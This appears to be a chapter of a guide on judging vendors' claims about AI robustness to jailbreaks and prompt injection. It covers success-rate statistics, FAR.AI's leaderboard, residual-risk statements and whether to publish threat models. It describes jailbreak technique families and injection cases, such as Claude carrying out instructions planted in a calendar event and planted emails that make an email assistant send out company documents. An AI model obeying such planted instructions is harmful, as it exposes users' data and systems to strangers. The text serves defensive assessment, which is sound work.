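In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme says his estimates apply to an attacker who has no more resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. They cover only errors that the fuzzer can trigger and the checking program can recognize. For example, if a fault in a phone app appears only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, the estimate leaves that fault out. Similarly, the email vendor's employees typed every attack into the chat, so no calculation from their results can cover attacks that arrive in an email.

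Every bound in this section applies only to p, the average success rate over the attacks the tester was likely to choose. A real attacker chooses differently, and these bounds don't limit that attacker's success rate. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible techniques works. A tester who makes 1,000 random choices among them has a 37% chance of never picking it, and would then report an upper bound of 0.3%. That bound is correct for random choices, since the true rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who has read about the working technique on a forum succeeds every time.

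FAR.AI's tests show how large this effect can be. Of its 1,000 random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 were universal jailbreaks, which gives a rate of 1.8% and a 95% upper bound of about 2.7%. The red-teamer, who drew on the same collection of more than 60 publicly documented techniques, had a rate of 231 out of 500, or 46%. The bound was valid for random attacks, but the expert's rate was 17 times the bound.

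None of the random attacks or the expert's attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual assumption that attempts are independent, the upper bounds on the success rate are 0.3% for the random attacks and 0.6% for the expert's. The expert's bound is higher only because she made fewer attacks, but it is more valuable because her attacks were much more likely to work on the models that did fail. Neither bound covers techniques outside the collection.

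When attackers adapt, counting campaigns makes more sense than counting attempts. Suppose the outside tester for Claim B works for two weeks and fails. That is only one observation, so the upper bound on the share of similar testers who would succeed in two weeks is 95%. If ten independent testers all failed, the bound would fall to 26%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 testers, all failing, and few vendors will pay for that many.

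The two-week test can still be useful. If the tester has broken nine of the last ten comparable products, her failure against this one is surprising and counts in the product's favour. That inference depends on her record and on how similar the products are, so an assessor has to defend it on those grounds. Multiplying her attempts and quoting 3/n would make the judgment look more precise than it is.

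### Comparing rates from different tests

Buyers often use success rates to choose between products. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that such comparisons often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. They require both conceptual coherence (the quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing) and measurement validity (each test must measure its quantity accurately). They found mistakes in well-known jailbreak research that are equivalent to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

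Huang and colleagues compared their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, which varies the settings that control the model's output, with a well-known method that optimizes a suffix. Their attack had a success rate of 89%, and the suffix method had 31%. But their attack sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while the suffix method got only one response per request. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The comparison therefore didn't show which method was better.

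Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any jailbreak. They sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with output randomness set high. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent power of some jailbreaks comes from asking repeatedly.

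A measured success rate isn't valid if the requests or the scorer are poor. In the same earlier study, Chu and colleagues' set of supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it has done nothing wrong, so the measured rate overstates the danger. Scorers can also favour one system over another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both. It still reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the balance of false positives and missed attacks differs between them. With real models, automated scorers frequently mistook a harmless way that Claude 2.1 responded for a successful attack, an error they rarely made with other models.

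They recommend that testers define what they are measuring, check that complying with each request would be harmful, and report the scorer's error rates separately for each system and attack method. Their definition of a threat model includes the distribution of the attacker's goals. An assessor would therefore ask how often each goal appeared in the test, because a vendor can change the average success rate by adding easy or hard goals.

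Gray Swan's benchmark meets more of these conditions than most, since every model faces the same attacks with the same number of attempts. But Anthropic tested its Claude models without additional safeguards and reached its competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. That difference would tend to favour the competitors, so it doesn't explain Opus 5's lead. The attacks came from a contest that included Gemini 3.1 Pro as a target, and Anthropic warns that this model's results are not directly comparable with the others. Anthropic also selected attacks that worked on many models, so the test is better at finding shared weaknesses than ones peculiar to Opus 5.

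The tracker's 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and the system card's 2.0% for Opus 5 are both success rates within 15 attempts, but they come from different publications. Before ranking the two models, an assessor would need to confirm that the scenarios, attacks and safeguards were the same. The difference is also small enough that different results on a few scenarios could reverse it.

The buyer of the email assistant could face the same problem. Suppose a rival vendor reports that attackers who planted instructions in emails succeeded 2% of the time within ten attempts. Comparing that figure with the first vendor's 0% doesn't show which assistant is safer. The rival's figure implies a single-attempt rate of at least 0.2%, while the first vendor's test can't rule out a rate of 3.2%, even for the typed jailbreaks it used. The rival has also tested the attack that the buyer fears. For a better comparison,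 the buyer could have one tester attack both products with the same emails and the same number of attempts.

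## Accounting for exclusions and residual risk

No test covers every attack, and a vendor may have good reasons for leaving some out, but the buyer is still exposed to those attacks. After working out what the results support, the assessor should find out how the untested attacks were accounted for.

### Three places for every attack

The vendor should have tested each attack the assessor can name, declared it out of scope, or listed it as a residual risk. If the vendor has done none of these, the claim has a gap, because the buyer has neither a test result for that attack nor a warning about it.

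The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for how computers communicate, has had a similar rule since 2003. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) requires anyone writing an IETF standard to describe which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)", which in-scope attacks can succeed against the protocol, and which ones it protects against. They must also consider a minimum list of attacks, such as eavesdropping and the secret alteration of messages. Testers of language models have not agreed on a minimum list, so the assessor has to supply one.

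For language models, the rule should say "tested" instead of "protects against". A protocol's designers can sometimes show from the design itself that an attack must fail, but the vendor of an AI system usually has only test results. If a tested attack succeeded, it should also be listed among the residual risks as a known failure.

Suppose the assessor asks the email assistant's vendor for its exclusions and receives four: off-topic text such as poems, logins with stolen passwords, break-ins at the vendor's own servers, and "social engineering", which normally means tricking people into helping an attacker. The vendor lists no residual risks. The assessor then writes down nine attacks and looks for each one in the vendor's documents.

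| Attack | Where the vendor accounts for it |
|---|---|
| A user places a forbidden request inside a fictional setting | Tested |
| A user encodes a forbidden request | Tested |
| A user gets the assistant to write poems | Out of scope |
| A thief logs in with an employee's password | Out of scope |
| An intruder reads mail on the vendor's servers | Out of scope |
| A user rewords a refused request over several turns | Nowhere |
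| A user makes a forbidden request in French | Nowhere |
| A stranger plants an instruction in an email | Nowhere, unless it counts as social engineering |
| A stranger plants an instruction in an attached image | Nowhere, unless it counts as social engineering |

Four of the nine are gaps or possible gaps, and they include the attack the buyer fears most.

This method finds only the gaps that somebody can think of. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, observes that a threat model includes some attacks, excludes others, and never considers the rest. One of his examples is a picture-cropping tool that Google added to Android phones in 2018. Five years later, researchers found that the tool marked part of a picture as cropped but left the data in the file, so someone who cropped a credit card number out of a photograph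 might still have shared the number. Even a complete account of the nine attacks would therefore leave out some of the danger.

### Good reasons for an exclusion

A vendor can reasonably exclude an attack if the harm is minor. If an employee gets the email assistant to write a poem, for example, the company loses only a little computing time. But an assessor should check that the vendor excluded the attack because it judged the harm to be minor, and not because the attack was inconvenient to deal with. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a post from around the end of 2024, gives three reasons why the company's bug bounty did not cover jailbreaks. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same one, and there may be infinitely many of them. The post adds that jailbreaks still have real, negative effects.

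Only the first of those reasons concerns harm, and it depends on what the user asks for, since a poem stays in the user's session but instructions for a poison might be used outside it. The other two concern the difficulty of running a scheme that pays the first person to report each flaw. Google's bounty does cover the theft of sensitive data and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection, according to *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo's poster for the DEF CON 34 hacker conference. The scope of a bounty therefore shows what a company will pay for, and an assessor shouldn't treat it as a list of what is dangerous. A vendor also can't cite a lack of bounty reports as evidence about attacks that the bounty excluded.

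Another good reason to exclude an attack is that a different control deals with it. The email vendor can leave stolen passwords to the company's login system if that system also requires a code from the employee's phone. When a protocol relies on another security layer, Rescorla and Korver require its authors to specify what protection they expect from that layer and what the combined system provides. Likewise, the vendor should name the control, identify who operates it, and describe what happens if it fails.

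Sometimes the control is weaker than the vendor assumes. Suppose the vendor excluded emails from colleagues because the company's mail system verifies senders. In 2003, Rescorla and Korver reproduced a warning that even fairly casual users could forge an email well enough to fool a naive recipient. Mail systems now check senders more carefully, but an attacker who has taken over a colleague's real account will pass those checks.

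A vendor can also exclude an attacker who could already do something worse. An intruder who controls the vendor's servers can read the mail without fooling the assistant, so a claim about prompt attacks can fairly leave this intruder out. The buyer still needs to find out separately how well the servers are protected. Rescorla and Korver note that protocol designers generally ignore physical attacks on the computers at either end of a connection. They make an exception where breaking into one machine would compromise many others. A vendor's server that holds the mail of a thousand companies is in a similar position.

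Vendors can take this argument too far, for example by claiming that planted emails add no new danger because a con artist could phone an employee and ask for a contract. Rescorla and Korver reject the same reasoning, which many people applied to denial-of-service attacks (attacks that overload a system until it stops working). Preventing one kind, the SYN flood, was worthwhile even though attackers could switch to another, because it was so easy, anonymous and effective that they preferred it. A planted email has the same advantages over a phone call. The attacker can send it to 10,000 companies at almost no cost, while every phone call takes a person's time and risks exposing the caller.

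### Exclusions that empty the claim

The vendor's fourth exclusion, social engineering, is the most troubling because it is ambiguous. It is harmless if it covers only attempts to trick people, but after a leak the vendor could argue that it also covers emails that trick the assistant. The claim would then exclude the most likely attack on a product that reads mail from strangers, and would be of little use to the buyer.

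The IETF guidelines restrict this kind of exclusion. Rescorla and Korver do not accept a discussion limited to threats on a local network, because the IETF expects people to use its standards across the whole internet. Authors who want to exclude the wider internet must at least justify it. The email assistant's equivalent of the wider internet is an inbox that anyone can write to.

An exclusion that appears only after a successful attack deserves even more suspicion, although it can be hard to establish when a vendor adopted it. In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect Anthropic's Claude to other programs on a user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the researchers asked Claude to check their latest calendar events and "take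 care of it", and that Claude carried out instructions planted in one of the events. Because the extensions run with full privileges, the attacker could execute commands on the computer. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity rating and said it affected 50 extensions.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model". The company argued that users choose which extensions to install, and that the attack works only if they have allowed the extensions to run without asking first. LayerX's researcher objected that such tools need deep access to sensitive data to be useful, yet their developers do not see themselves as responsible for users' security.

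Anthropic was in effect arguing that another control, the permission prompt, covers the attack. This is reasonable if users understand that turning off the prompts exposes them to anyone who can send them a calendar invitation. But a user who lets an assistant act without asking has probably not considered that a stranger might give it orders. It also matters whether users could have read about the exclusion before installing an extension, which Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report.

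An assessor can prevent this kind of dispute by asking for a scope declaration dated before the test. Some attacks will still surprise everyone, and it would be unfair to blame a vendor for not listing them in advance. Once such an attack has succeeded, though, the vendor should list it as a residual risk, with its success rate, until there is a fix. If the vendor declares it out of scope instead, the claim stays technically true and the buyer may never learn about the failure.

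### Whether a reader can apply the declaration

Two careful readers could disagree about what "social engineering" covers. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) propose a standard that would rule out such terms. Anyone who thinks of a new threat should be able to tell easily, from a concise section on the threat model, whether and how it is in scope. They call a statement of what a system does not protect against a negative guarantee, and they find that AI researchers have worked mainly on positive ones. They consider listing a few exclusions an important first step towards describing everything that is out of scope, which they concede will take time.

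An assessor can apply the standard by thinking of several threats that the declaration doesn't mention and asking two people to classify them without consulting each other or the vendor. Three threats are enough for the email assistant. A stranger plants an instruction in a calendar invitation. A thief plants one in an email from a colleague's account. A supplier's email contains a hidden line that makes the assistant give the wrong bank account number when it summarizes an invoice. Under the vendor's four exclusions, the two readers could easily disagree about all three, because it's unclear whether each one is social engineering.

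A rule works better than a list here. Suppose the vendor writes that the claim covers only content from someone other than the user that makes the assistant send, delete or change something without the user's request. The calendar invitation and the email from the colleague's account are both in scope if they make the assistant do any of these things, because the thief using the colleague's account isn't the user. The false account number is out of scope because the assistant only writes a summary, even though the user might then pay a thief. A buyer who objects to that exclusion can respond by asking the vendor to widen the rule or by telling staff to check account numbers themselves.

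The assessor has to check both that readers can apply the declaration and that the remaining scope includes the most likely attacks. For example, "The claim covers only messages that the user types in English" is clear, but it could still be useless because it excludes every attack planted in an email.

Vendors sometimes object that a clear list of exclusions helps attackers choose what to target, but such a list reveals much less than a working attack does, and few attackers would need it to think of emailing an email assistant. Hall and colleagues answer a broader version of this objection by pointing out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and that a malicious person may find it independently. They also describe a common compromise among security researchers, who tell the developer about a flaw first and the public later, after there has been time for a fix.

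### What a residual-risk statement should contain

*Framing Risk* (2023) defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", a definition from the International Organization for Standardization. The document is part of an AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. NIST expects documenting this risk to make providers consider it fully and to inform end users about possible harm. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organization should tolerate, so a statement of residual risk has to give buyers enough information to decide for themselves.

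A statement of residual risk should begin with the known failures and their rates. It should also describe the harm each failure could cause, because NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A 4% chance that an attack changes a meeting time is a very different risk from a 4% chance that it leaks a contract.

The conditions that nobody tested also need to be accounted for. Vendors may be tempted to count a weak or failed test as a success, and *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, October 2026) shows how to resist this. The paper describes training a model to respond to a tool's output as if any planted instructions in it were absent. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks, this training cut the attack success rate against Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. The model still completed 83.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared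 with 84.5% before the training.

Dhouib and colleagues limit their claim to static attacks. In their threat model, the attacker can write into a tool's output but cannot change the user's request or the model. They also tried an adaptive attack with PISmith, one of the attack tools in the study by He and colleagues. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith's reward stayed at zero, so it had nothing to learn from. Dhouib and colleagues left these results out, wrote that a failed run is not evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks, and described the question as open.

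They were right to do so, because the search program had never got started. But if the reward stayed at zero for most combinations, it presumably rose for some, and reporting those results would have been informative. Their abstract also refers to prompt injections without the word "static", so a vendor who quoted only the abstract would leave out that limit. A vendor whose customers face adaptive attackers should list adaptive attacks as an untested residual risk next to the headline figure.

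The statement should also set out the assumptions behind the results. Rescorla and Korver give a good model in their sample text on Unix passwords, where they explain what the security depends on and how it could fail. They write that the login is secure only to the extent that attackers have difficulty guessing or obtaining a password of at most eight characters. They then describe two ways to obtain one, and add that delays between login attempts help only if attackers are impatient.

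Compensating controls are measures that limit the damage when the main defence fails. Dhouib and colleagues describe their training as one layer of defence that doesn't replace access control, sandboxing (running a program where it can't affect the rest of the system) or least privilege (giving each tool only the permissions it needs). A statement should include whether these controls were on during the test. If they were, the results apply to the whole product; otherwise, the buyer can hope for somewhat better results in use, but nobody has measured how much better.

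A named person also has to accept the residual risk. This should be someone at the buyer's company with the authority to refuse the product, because the vendor can vouch for the figures but can't accept a loss on the buyer's behalf. That person may not bear most of the loss. NIST points out that residual risk directly affects end users and other people, who in the email assistant's case include the clients whose contracts are in the mailbox.

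Finally, the statement needs a limit on how long it holds. *Security Science (SecSci)* (Pavlovic and Seidel, 2025) expands on Pavlovic's remark that every security claim has a lifetime. A claim always concerns a particular system and attack model, and either may need revision. Pavlovic and Seidel recall protocols that expert committees had examined for years but that proved insecure soon after people began using them. In most cases the security proof and the attack were both logically sound, because the attack exploited something that the proof's model of the protocol had left out.

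Böhme gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core of 8,700 lines. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof to show that it kept information confidential. The proof did not cover timing, and four years later the Spectre attack showed that someone could work out secrets from small differences in how long a processor took to run a program.

A residual-risk statement should lapse if the product changes or someone discovers a relevant new attack. It also needs an expiry date, because a developer may change a model without telling the vendor, and a new attack may circulate privately for months.

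### A statement for the email assistant

Suppose the vendor takes the assessor's advice and tests 50 planted emails in June, using ten injection techniques that it had not used to tune its filter. The testers enable sending and turn off the confirmation screen for outgoing messages. Two of the emails succeed. The vendor could then write the following statement.

> This statement describes the residual risk of the email assistant, release 4.2, on 30 June. A stranger's email can make the assistant send company documents to an outside address. Two of our 50 planted emails (4%) did this, both by disguising the instruction as an earlier message from the user, and we have not yet fixed the problem. In March, none of 1,000 typed jailbreaks succeeded, but they used only 20 techniques, and we had already tuned the filter on 14 of them. Nobody has checked our scoring program against human judgment.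 We have not tested attackers who revise their emails after a failure, and we expect them to succeed more than 4% of the time. We have also not tested instructions in images or attachments, conversations of several turns, or any language except English. We assume that only the user can type into the chat and that the assistant cannot open files outside the mailbox. Our results do not apply where either assumption is false. Normally, the assistant asks the user to confirm every message to an outside address, but we turned this off for the June test. We do not know how often users confirm a message without reading it. Our head of security vouches for these figures. The customer's chief operating officer accepts the remaining risk for all mailboxes except the legal department's, which the assistant will not read. This statement expires on 31 December, or earlier if we change the model, the filter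 or the assistant's tools, if an attack succeeds against any customer, or if someone publishes an injection technique that works on the underlying model.

This statement makes the product look worse than the brochure did, but the buyer can use it. If the company receives 2,000 hostile emails a year, all similar to those in the test, about 80 would succeed with the confirmation screen off. The buyer might decide to require confirmation, train employees to read what they confirm, and schedule a new test for December. A more cautious buyer might reasonably refuse the product until the vendor has fixed the known failure, even if the vendor has been honest about the residual risks.

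Many vendors would prefer a single sentence, such as "No system is perfectly secure, and customers should follow good security practice." That would be just as true if 40 of the 50 emails had succeeded, and a competitor could use it unchanged. Because no test result could contradict it, it gives the buyer no reason to change a setting or keep a mailbox out of the system's reach. It also never goes out of date. It may be most useful to the vendor after a leak, when the vendor can cite it as a warning. An assessor should not count it as listing any attack, so the French requests, the reworded requests and the attached images would all remain gaps.

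## Judging a claim when the threat model or test set is withheld

Instead of writing a residual-risk statement, the email assistant's vendor could have told the buyer that its threat model and test set were both confidential "for security reasons". The assessor should then ask about each separately, because secrecy is much easier to justify for a test set, which contains attacks that may still work against some systems, than for a threat model.

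### Reasons to keep a test set secret

The obvious reason to withhold a test set is that attackers could use it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, criminals can use it to extract dangerous information until developers fix the affected models. Gleave heads FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers himself.

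Publishing attacks that failed can also be dangerous, because they may work on other models. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against several models, and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but 448 were for Grok 4.5. If Anthropic had run those attacks and published them all as evidence of its model's resistance, it would have given attackers 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. A vendor can therefore have a good reason to withhold a test set even if its own product passed every test.

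The other reason is that developers may train on whatever testers publish, even in good faith, and the test then measures little. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well than adapted ones, because developers patch the exact attacks that circulate widely.

Neither reason justifies permanent secrecy for every attack. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) released 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. These had succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates under automated single-turn attacks. They judged that the release added little risk because many similar collections were already public. They also removed sensitive material, told the developers of the defences beforehand, and required people to apply for access to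 the full set.

The email vendor's 1,000 typed jailbreaks came from published collections, so withholding them protects almost nobody. But the vendor should withhold the two planted emails that extracted company documents in June until it has fixed the problem.

### Whether a threat model guides attackers

Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), who have both written books on designing secure software, argue in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that the benefits of publishing a threat model far outweigh the danger of helping attackers, which vendors often raise. They count any document as a threat model if it covers what the developers are building, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good job. It might be a design analysis or the rules of a bug bounty.

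Their main argument is that "secure" means different things to different customers. With a threat model, a customer can check whether the product covers the threats that matter to her and can disagree with the vendor about a particular threat. Without one, she has to reconstruct what the designers intended. Their example is the contact-tracing system that Apple and Google designed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many objections concerned designs people had only imagined, and a public document on risks and mitigations at least gave the debate some facts.

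They reply to the roadmap objection that if a threat model would help an attacker, the product probably has a real vulnerability, which the vendor should fix instead of hiding. They say they have seen a true conflict only when developers analysed a product after shipping it and had to keep a weakness so that older systems would still work. Even then, they think customers should know. They add that determined attackers can find weaknesses without the vendor's threat model. Iran presumably kept details of its Natanz nuclear site secret, and the Stuxnet malware apparently succeeded there anyway.

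The Natanz example shows only that secrecy can fail against attackers with enormous resources. The email vendor is worried about fraudsters, who might well give up sooner if they had less information. The advice to fix the vulnerability also assumes that a fix exists, but no vendor can fully repair a language model's tendency to follow planted instructions. An honest threat model for the email assistant will therefore include weaknesses that remain after publication.

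Even so, publication is usually the better choice. Attackers can learn little from a threat model or a list of exclusions that they couldn't find out by sending the assistant a few emails, and the buyer needs the same facts to decide which mailboxes to connect. Kohnfelder and Shostack wrote a position paper and left measuring the benefits to later research. But the harm that vendors fear from publishing a threat model, as opposed to a list of working attacks, is also largely unmeasured.

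Much of the remaining risk lies in details that a vendor can remove. Kohnfelder and Shostack advise cutting employees' names, links to internal bug reports and trade secrets, then restoring any context lost in the cuts. A vendor can name a protection without explaining it, as in "our trade secret X defends against Y". Banknote printers similarly admit to using hidden marks to detect forgeries without revealing the marks. Someone should also read the document as an attacker would and look for threats that lack a good mitigation.

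They warn against deleting threats that the vendor considers solved, because readers would then not know whether the designers had thought of them. Deleting every such threat would leave only one sentence: "All threats discovered in threat modeling have been fully mitigated." They also want each threat listed with its mitigation, because readers given only a list of covered threats would have to trust the vendor.

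The email vendor could therefore disclose that its filter checks the text of incoming emails but not the text inside images, and that the assistant asks for confirmation before it sends anything outside the company. It could withhold the score at which the filter blocks an email and the phrases that raise the score, because an attacker could use those details to tune a message and the buyer can decide without them.

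### The four combinations

A vendor can publish the threat model, the test set, both, or neither. The table assumes that outsiders can obtain the product and have permission to test it.

| What the vendor publishes | What an outsider can replicate | What could refute the claim | What the buyer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and test set | The vendor's test, and new tests against the same kind of attacker | A different result from the same attacks, or too many successes by new attacks within the threat model | That the vendor did not train on the test set, and that customers get the version it tested |
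| Threat model only | New tests against the same kind of attacker | Too many successes by new attacks within the threat model | The vendor's own results, and the variety of its attacks |
| Test set only | The vendor's test | A different result from the same attacks | That these attacks resemble the ones the buyer will face |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing that the vendor would have to accept | Everything |

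Suppose the email vendor publishes its June statement and the 50 planted emails. In August, the buyer's technician sends the same 50 to her own copy of the assistant. If about two succeed, she has confirmed the vendor's figure. If 15 succeed, either the figure was wrong or the product has changed. If none succeed, the vendor may have fixed the weakness, or it may only have trained the filter to recognize those 50 emails. She can find out which by writing and sending new ones.

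If the vendor publishes only the threat model and Claim B, the buyer can't check how the vendor got its result, but she can still hire a consultant to test the claim with fresh emails. The consultant who obtained a contract on the ninth day needed nothing from the vendor's files, and her success refuted the claim. If she had failed, the buyer would still have learned something and would have had less need of the vendor's test.

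Publishing only the test set helps much less. Anyone could rerun the 1,000 typed jailbreaks and get zero successes again. But if a planted email then caused a contract to leak, the vendor could reply that it never claimed to stop planted emails. A careful reader might guess from the attacks that the vendor had only typed English messages in mind, but the vendor wouldn't be bound by that guess.

The original brochure is the fourth case. The buyer can't repeat the test, and the vendor can explain away any later leak. She should give the claim about as much weight as the vendor's general reputation, and base her decision on a test of her own or on how little damage the assistant could do if its ability to send messages were switched off.

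If a vendor will publish only one document, the assessor should ask for the threat model, because outsiders can write new attacks but only the vendor can say what the product is meant to resist. If outsiders can't get access to the product, they can't use the threat model to test it, so the vendor's results matter more.

Replication also depends on the model's settings. Cisco's multi-turn results for Grok 4.1 Fast differed by more than 40 percentage points depending on its reasoning mode. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), no public benchmark or model card that Cisco's researchers reviewed reported such variation. An outsider who had the attacks but not the setting could get a different result and wrongly accuse the vendor of lying.

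### Substitutes for a published test set

A vendor that withholds its attacks can still publish a taxonomy of them with a few samples. This supports a claim about coverage, since readers can see which mechanisms the testers tried and write their own variants. But samples picked by the vendor may be unrepresentative. It is better for the assessor to choose attacks at random from a numbered list and read them in private. If a tenth of the attacks did not match the vendor's description, 30 random picks would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

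The vendor can also publish a hash of the test set before running the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The hash doesn't reveal the attacks, but an auditor who later sees the file can use it to confirm that the vendor didn't remove the ones that succeeded. Publishing the hash costs nothing, although it doesn't help the auditor judge whether the attacks were any good.

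A private test set run by a third party is better evidence, because the developer can't train on attacks it has never seen and every product faces the same ones. MLCommons keeps its attack strings secret for this reason. *Fortress*, Scale AI's test of safeguards against threats to national security and public safety, is partly public. Experts wrote more than 1,000 adversarial prompts for it, and Scale AI released 500 and kept a private set to prevent contamination. Readers can inspect the public prompts to judge the quality of the test. If a model does far better on the public prompts than on equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably trained on them.

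When the threat model or test set is withheld, an assessor has to rely on trust in the tester, and so should ask who paid for the test and who could have stopped publication. Gray Swan (2026) distinguishes its private evaluations for AI developers from its public tracker, which it funds itself and keeps under its full editorial control. This is a sensible policy, but the developers are still its clients.

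The vendor may instead offer to show everything to a buyer who signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). This can support a strong conclusion, but only for the person who reads the documents. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider disclosure under an NDA better than nothing, but point out that it loses the benefit of wide review and makes evaluation burdensome for prospective customers, who need the information before they choose a supplier. For example, a hospital comparing six infusion pumps is unlikely to negotiate an NDA for each one first.

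The terms of the confidentiality agreement also matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend that agreements with red-teamers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let the red-teamers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. A buyer could ask for similar terms. Suppose the email vendor lets the assessor read all 1,000 attacks at its office, and she finds that none arrived in an email. If the agreement forbids her to tell even her client's insurer, other people who read the brochure can still be misled.

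### Bounties and outside testers

A bug bounty can make up for a withheld threat model if its rules are public, because the rules show which attack results the company counts as failures of its system. The bounty's value as evidence of resistance depends on who took part and who judged the entries.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize the current bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted, sign an NDA and let the developer grade their work against criteria they can't see. Some capable people may refuse those terms. The developer also has a reason to mark entries down, because admitting to a universal jailbreak would embarrass it. A report that nobody found a universal jailbreak could therefore mean that nobody found one, that the best attackers stayed away, or that the developer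 decided the best entry didn't qualify.

Developers can disagree about how severe a jailbreak is. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard, Gleave says that one developer may dismiss what FAR.AI considers a severe universal jailbreak as not on its roadmap, while another treats the same kind of output as a top priority. Gleave too has an interest in how people rate jailbreaks, because his organization's business is finding them, and this is another argument for a shared scale.

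The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a framework for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three, for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Forum asked for comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the draft before then. If developers adopt something like it, outsiders will at least know which jailbreaks a bounty's report of "none found" rules out.

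Grading is much simpler for the email assistant. The vendor could offer $5,000 to anyone whose email makes the assistant send a marked document to an address outside a test company, and then check only whether the document arrived. After six months, the vendor should publish the number of claims it rejected, with reasons. It should also publish how many people tried and roughly how long they spent, because a bounty will have no winners if nobody enters.

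Open access for outside testers best protects the buyer from having to rely on the vendor's judgment, because the testers choose their own attacks and publish their own results. Testers also need permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing a model for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply to jailbreaks. Testers also need a way to report what they find. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of SpaceXAI, then called xAI, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

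Anthropic's disclosure programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone without an NDA, and researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like to see similar programmes for other kinds of harm. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify all affected developers and publish statistics. Conventional software has had a coordination centre for vulnerability reports since 1988. Until AI has an equivalent, a lack of public reports about a product is poor evidence that it resists attack.

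### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, combines several of these substitutes. It has a published threat model and method, an outside tester, and a partly public test set. It explicitly tests known attacks. The attacker uses each model through its normal API, wants help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber attacks, and combines mostly public techniques.

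Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example by presenting it as a gap in a fictitious technical handbook. Another 21 add support such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 transform the text or turn it into an image, and six are scripted follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The 1,000 random attacks and the red-teamer's 500 each covered the 23 techniques that carry the request evenly, which kept her from just refining her best attack.

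To save money, FAR.AI tested each attack in three stages. It first tried the attack on eight harmful requests in a domain and continued if the attack worked on at least half. It then tried 24 new requests and again required success on at least half. Finally, it tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them. Half of the requests in each domain state a plainly harmful aim, and the other half ask for technical information that has little legitimate use.

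The table gives the results for the four current models. Average spend is the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The last column is a stricter estimate of what one attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak in a given domain, after discounting attacks that are variants of the same idea.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average spend per jailbreak | Estimated cost of the first, by domain |
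|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |
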